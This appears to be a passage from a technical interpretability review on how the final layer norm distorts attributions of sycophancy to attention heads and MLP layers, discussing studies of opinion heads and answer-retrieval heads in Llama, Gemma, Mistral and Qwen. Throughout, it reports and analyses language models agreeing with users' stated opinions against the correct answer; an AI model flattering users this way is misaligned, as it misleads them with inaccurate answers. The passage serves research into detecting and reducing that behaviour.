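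A missing division by σ could explain the height of the peak. In the two-token case, a gap of 2 gives a divergence of about 1.5. If σ were 9 and the lens didn't divide by it, the gap and the divergence would both be 18. Growth in the stream is a less plausible explanation for the fall, because even with the division, σ would have to increase about 40-fold in seven layers. More likely, the last layers make the predictions similar again. The lens reads only the first token of the reply, and in the paper's example, three of the four replies from the neutral and sycophantic personas begin with "That". A peak at layer 33 is therefore weak evidence of commitment to a particular output.

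### What intervention scores include

Patching and ablation rerun the model, so the final norm is recomputed after the change and researchers don't have to choose how to treat it. The 49% error that Baroni and colleagues measured for DLA in GPT-2 therefore doesn't apply to these scores. But the scores measure total effects, and the norm can still influence a ranking through the quantity researchers choose to measure.

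Sun and colleagues rank components by how much restoring their original output raises the correct option's probability. Equal changes in L can produce very different changes in probability. With only two options, lowering L from 6 to 2 raises the correct answer's probability by 12 percentage points, whereas lowering it from 2 to −2 raises it by 76. A component that acts mostly on prompts where the model is confidently wrong would therefore rank lower by probability than by logit difference. Since σ affects how far L is from zero, it also affects how much each prompt contributes to the ranking. This is unlikely to change which heads rank highest in their study, because one or a few heads in each model have much larger effects than the rest, but it could reorder the others.

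Jain and colleagues tested 96 of Gemma 2 9B's 672 heads by measuring the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after removing each one. Twenty-six mattered more for the persona that agrees out of warmth than for the other two personas, and no head was specific to either of those two. The KL divergence has no sign and covers the whole vocabulary, so a head could score above zero just by making the model more or less confident.

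For small changes, we can estimate how much of a score could come from the final scale. If removing a head multiplies every logit by 1 + δ, the KL divergence is approximately

½ × δ² × (variance of the logits)

where the variance weights each token by its probability. With a variance of 4, a divergence of 0.005 would require a 5% change in σ. That is roughly the score of one of the more persona-specific heads in layer 22, and 5% would be a lot for a single head to cause. The final norm is therefore probably not responsible for most of the ranking. A more serious limitation is that the effects are small. Removing ten leading heads together had at most 4.4% of the effect of removing a whole layer's output.

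The norm could matter more for MLP layers. Pandey removed 16 of the 80 MLP layers in Qwen2.5-72B, one at a time, and measured the change in the logit difference between agreeing and disagreeing. The three largest increases came from late layers:

| MLP layer | Change in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| 62 | +4.03 |
| 74 | +2.22 |
| 78 | +4.70 |

Removing layer 70 had the opposite effect (−1.72). These layers had little influence on the shared heads, so Pandey suggests that they write directly towards the unembedding. The layers could also act through σ, as M does in the four-dimensional example.

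By the relation for direct effects, removing an MLP that has no projection on the answer direction can only multiply L by σ/σ′. For L to rise from 2 to 6.7, the scale would have to fall by 70%. If L started out negative, a change in scale alone couldn't raise it above zero. Part of an increase of 4.7 therefore probably comes from removing a real contribution against agreement, which the norm may have amplified. Layer 78 would be the easiest to check, because only one more layer and the final norm come after it. The check requires the MLP's DLA, the original L and the scale after the removal.

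Wang and colleagues patched the whole stream at layer 32 of Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing the stream from the opinion prompt with the one from the plain prompt reduced sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse replacement increased it to 47%. The model has 32 layers, so if the patch replaced the output of the last one, only the norm and the unembedding came after it, and the result had to match the other run. In that case, the experiment confirms that the two prompts produce different answers but doesn't help locate the cause.

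### Early opinion heads and late answer heads

Chen and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that direct logit attribution can miss the most important components for sycophancy. They copied the residual stream at the last token of the prompt without an opinion into other runs, one layer at a time. In the run where they had only swapped the answer letters, this had almost no effect up to layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B and a large effect from layer 17. In the run with the user's opinion, it began to restore the original answer around layer 12.

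The logit lens doesn't show the correct answer in those intermediate layers. At layer 16, it gives the correct answer a 23% probability among the four options on the plain prompt, which is close to chance. The paper doesn't mention the final norm here, and skipping it could flatten the curve. For example, a projection gap of 0.3 with a σ of 0.1 gives odds of about 20 to 1 after dividing by σ, but only 1.35 to 1 without dividing. However, patching the run with swapped letters puts the start of answer retrieval at the same layer, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the lens.

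Patching individual heads showed the same division. The researchers distinguish early "opinion heads", which matter only when the user has stated an opinion, from late "answer retrieval heads", which select an answer whatever the reason for it. On questions selected because the opinion had changed Llama's answer, replacing the outputs of just four opinion heads with their outputs without the opinion reduced sycophancy from 100% to 13.5%.

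| Model | Opinion heads restored | Sycophancy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 13.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 10 | 18.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 23.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 13.1% |

Removing a head is a cruder intervention because it also removes the head's other functions. Removing one opinion head in Llama still raised accuracy on prompts with an opinion by up to 44%, while lowering accuracy on plain prompts by at most 6%. The largest gains were 16% in Mistral and 17.8% in Gemma, because the opinion signal in those models is spread across more heads.

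We can see what different treatments of the norm would do to these two kinds of component with some illustrative numbers. Suppose that L is 6, an opinion head has no projection on the answer direction, and two late components have similar DLA scores:

| Component | Share of the stream's squared length | DLA | Linearised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late MLP | 2% | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Answer retrieval head | 0.1% | 0.45 | 0.44 |
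| Opinion head | 0.1% | 0 | −0.006 |

Linearising reverses the order of the late components. The opinion head stays near zero, and its small negative score reflects only the length of its output. Recomputing the norm after removing the head would give a similarly small number, because that calculation also holds the later layers' outputs fixed. How the norm is treated can therefore change the order of late components, but finding early components that act indirectly requires an intervention that recomputes the later layers.

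Chen and colleagues used DLA in one control experiment to test whether opinion heads simply copy tokens. They measured each head's direct contribution to the next token in repeated random sequences and compared it with the head's contributions to 512 unrelated tokens, so the scale cancels. No opinion head in any of the three models met the threshold for copying. This suggests that the heads don't generally write in the direction of the token they attend to, but the sequences contained no user opinions, so the test doesn't measure the heads' direct effect on sycophancy.

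In another experiment, the researchers transferred a head's output from one trivia question to an unrelated one. This made the first question's wrong answer considerably more likely in the second for answer retrieval heads, but the effect was only about a fifth as large for opinion heads. Opinion heads therefore seem to write mainly a reference to the user's preferred answer, which later heads use to look up that answer in the prompt. There is no reason to expect such a reference to align with the answer's unembedding vector.

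The opinion heads also had similar effects in two other formats, which a ranking based on one pair of answer tokens can't show. Their patching effects in the original multiple-choice format correlated at 0.85 with their effects on free-form trivia questions, and at 0.86 when the user described an answer without naming it. In both cases, eight of the top ten heads were the same. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", the correlation fell to 0.27, and different heads appeared to suppress the original answer. The evidence therefore supports a common mechanism for stated opinions, but not for every form of sycophancy.

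Relying on direct contributions could also mislead readers about what chat training changes. The ten strongest answer retrieval heads had almost the same average effect in the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B (0.117 and 0.118). The average effect of the chat model's ten strongest opinion heads more than doubled, from 0.051 in the base model to 0.116 in the chat model. A comparison using direct logit attribution would probably highlight the late heads and miss most of this difference.

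Sun and colleagues found a similar division of roles when models process persuasive passages. In Llama 3, the leading component is head 24 in layer 17, the same depth at which Chen and colleagues found that answer retrieval begins. The head copies whichever option it attends to. Restoring its entire output raised the correct option's probability by 47.3 percentage points, and restoring only its attention pattern raised it by 42.1 points, so persuasion works mostly by changing which option the head attends to.

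Heads in earlier layers cause that change by attending to keywords in the passage and altering the representations of the answer options. Unlike Chen and colleagues' opinion heads, which act at the last token of the prompt, these heads act at the option tokens. Their outputs never enter the sum that the final norm divides, so a DLA list for the answer wouldn't include them.
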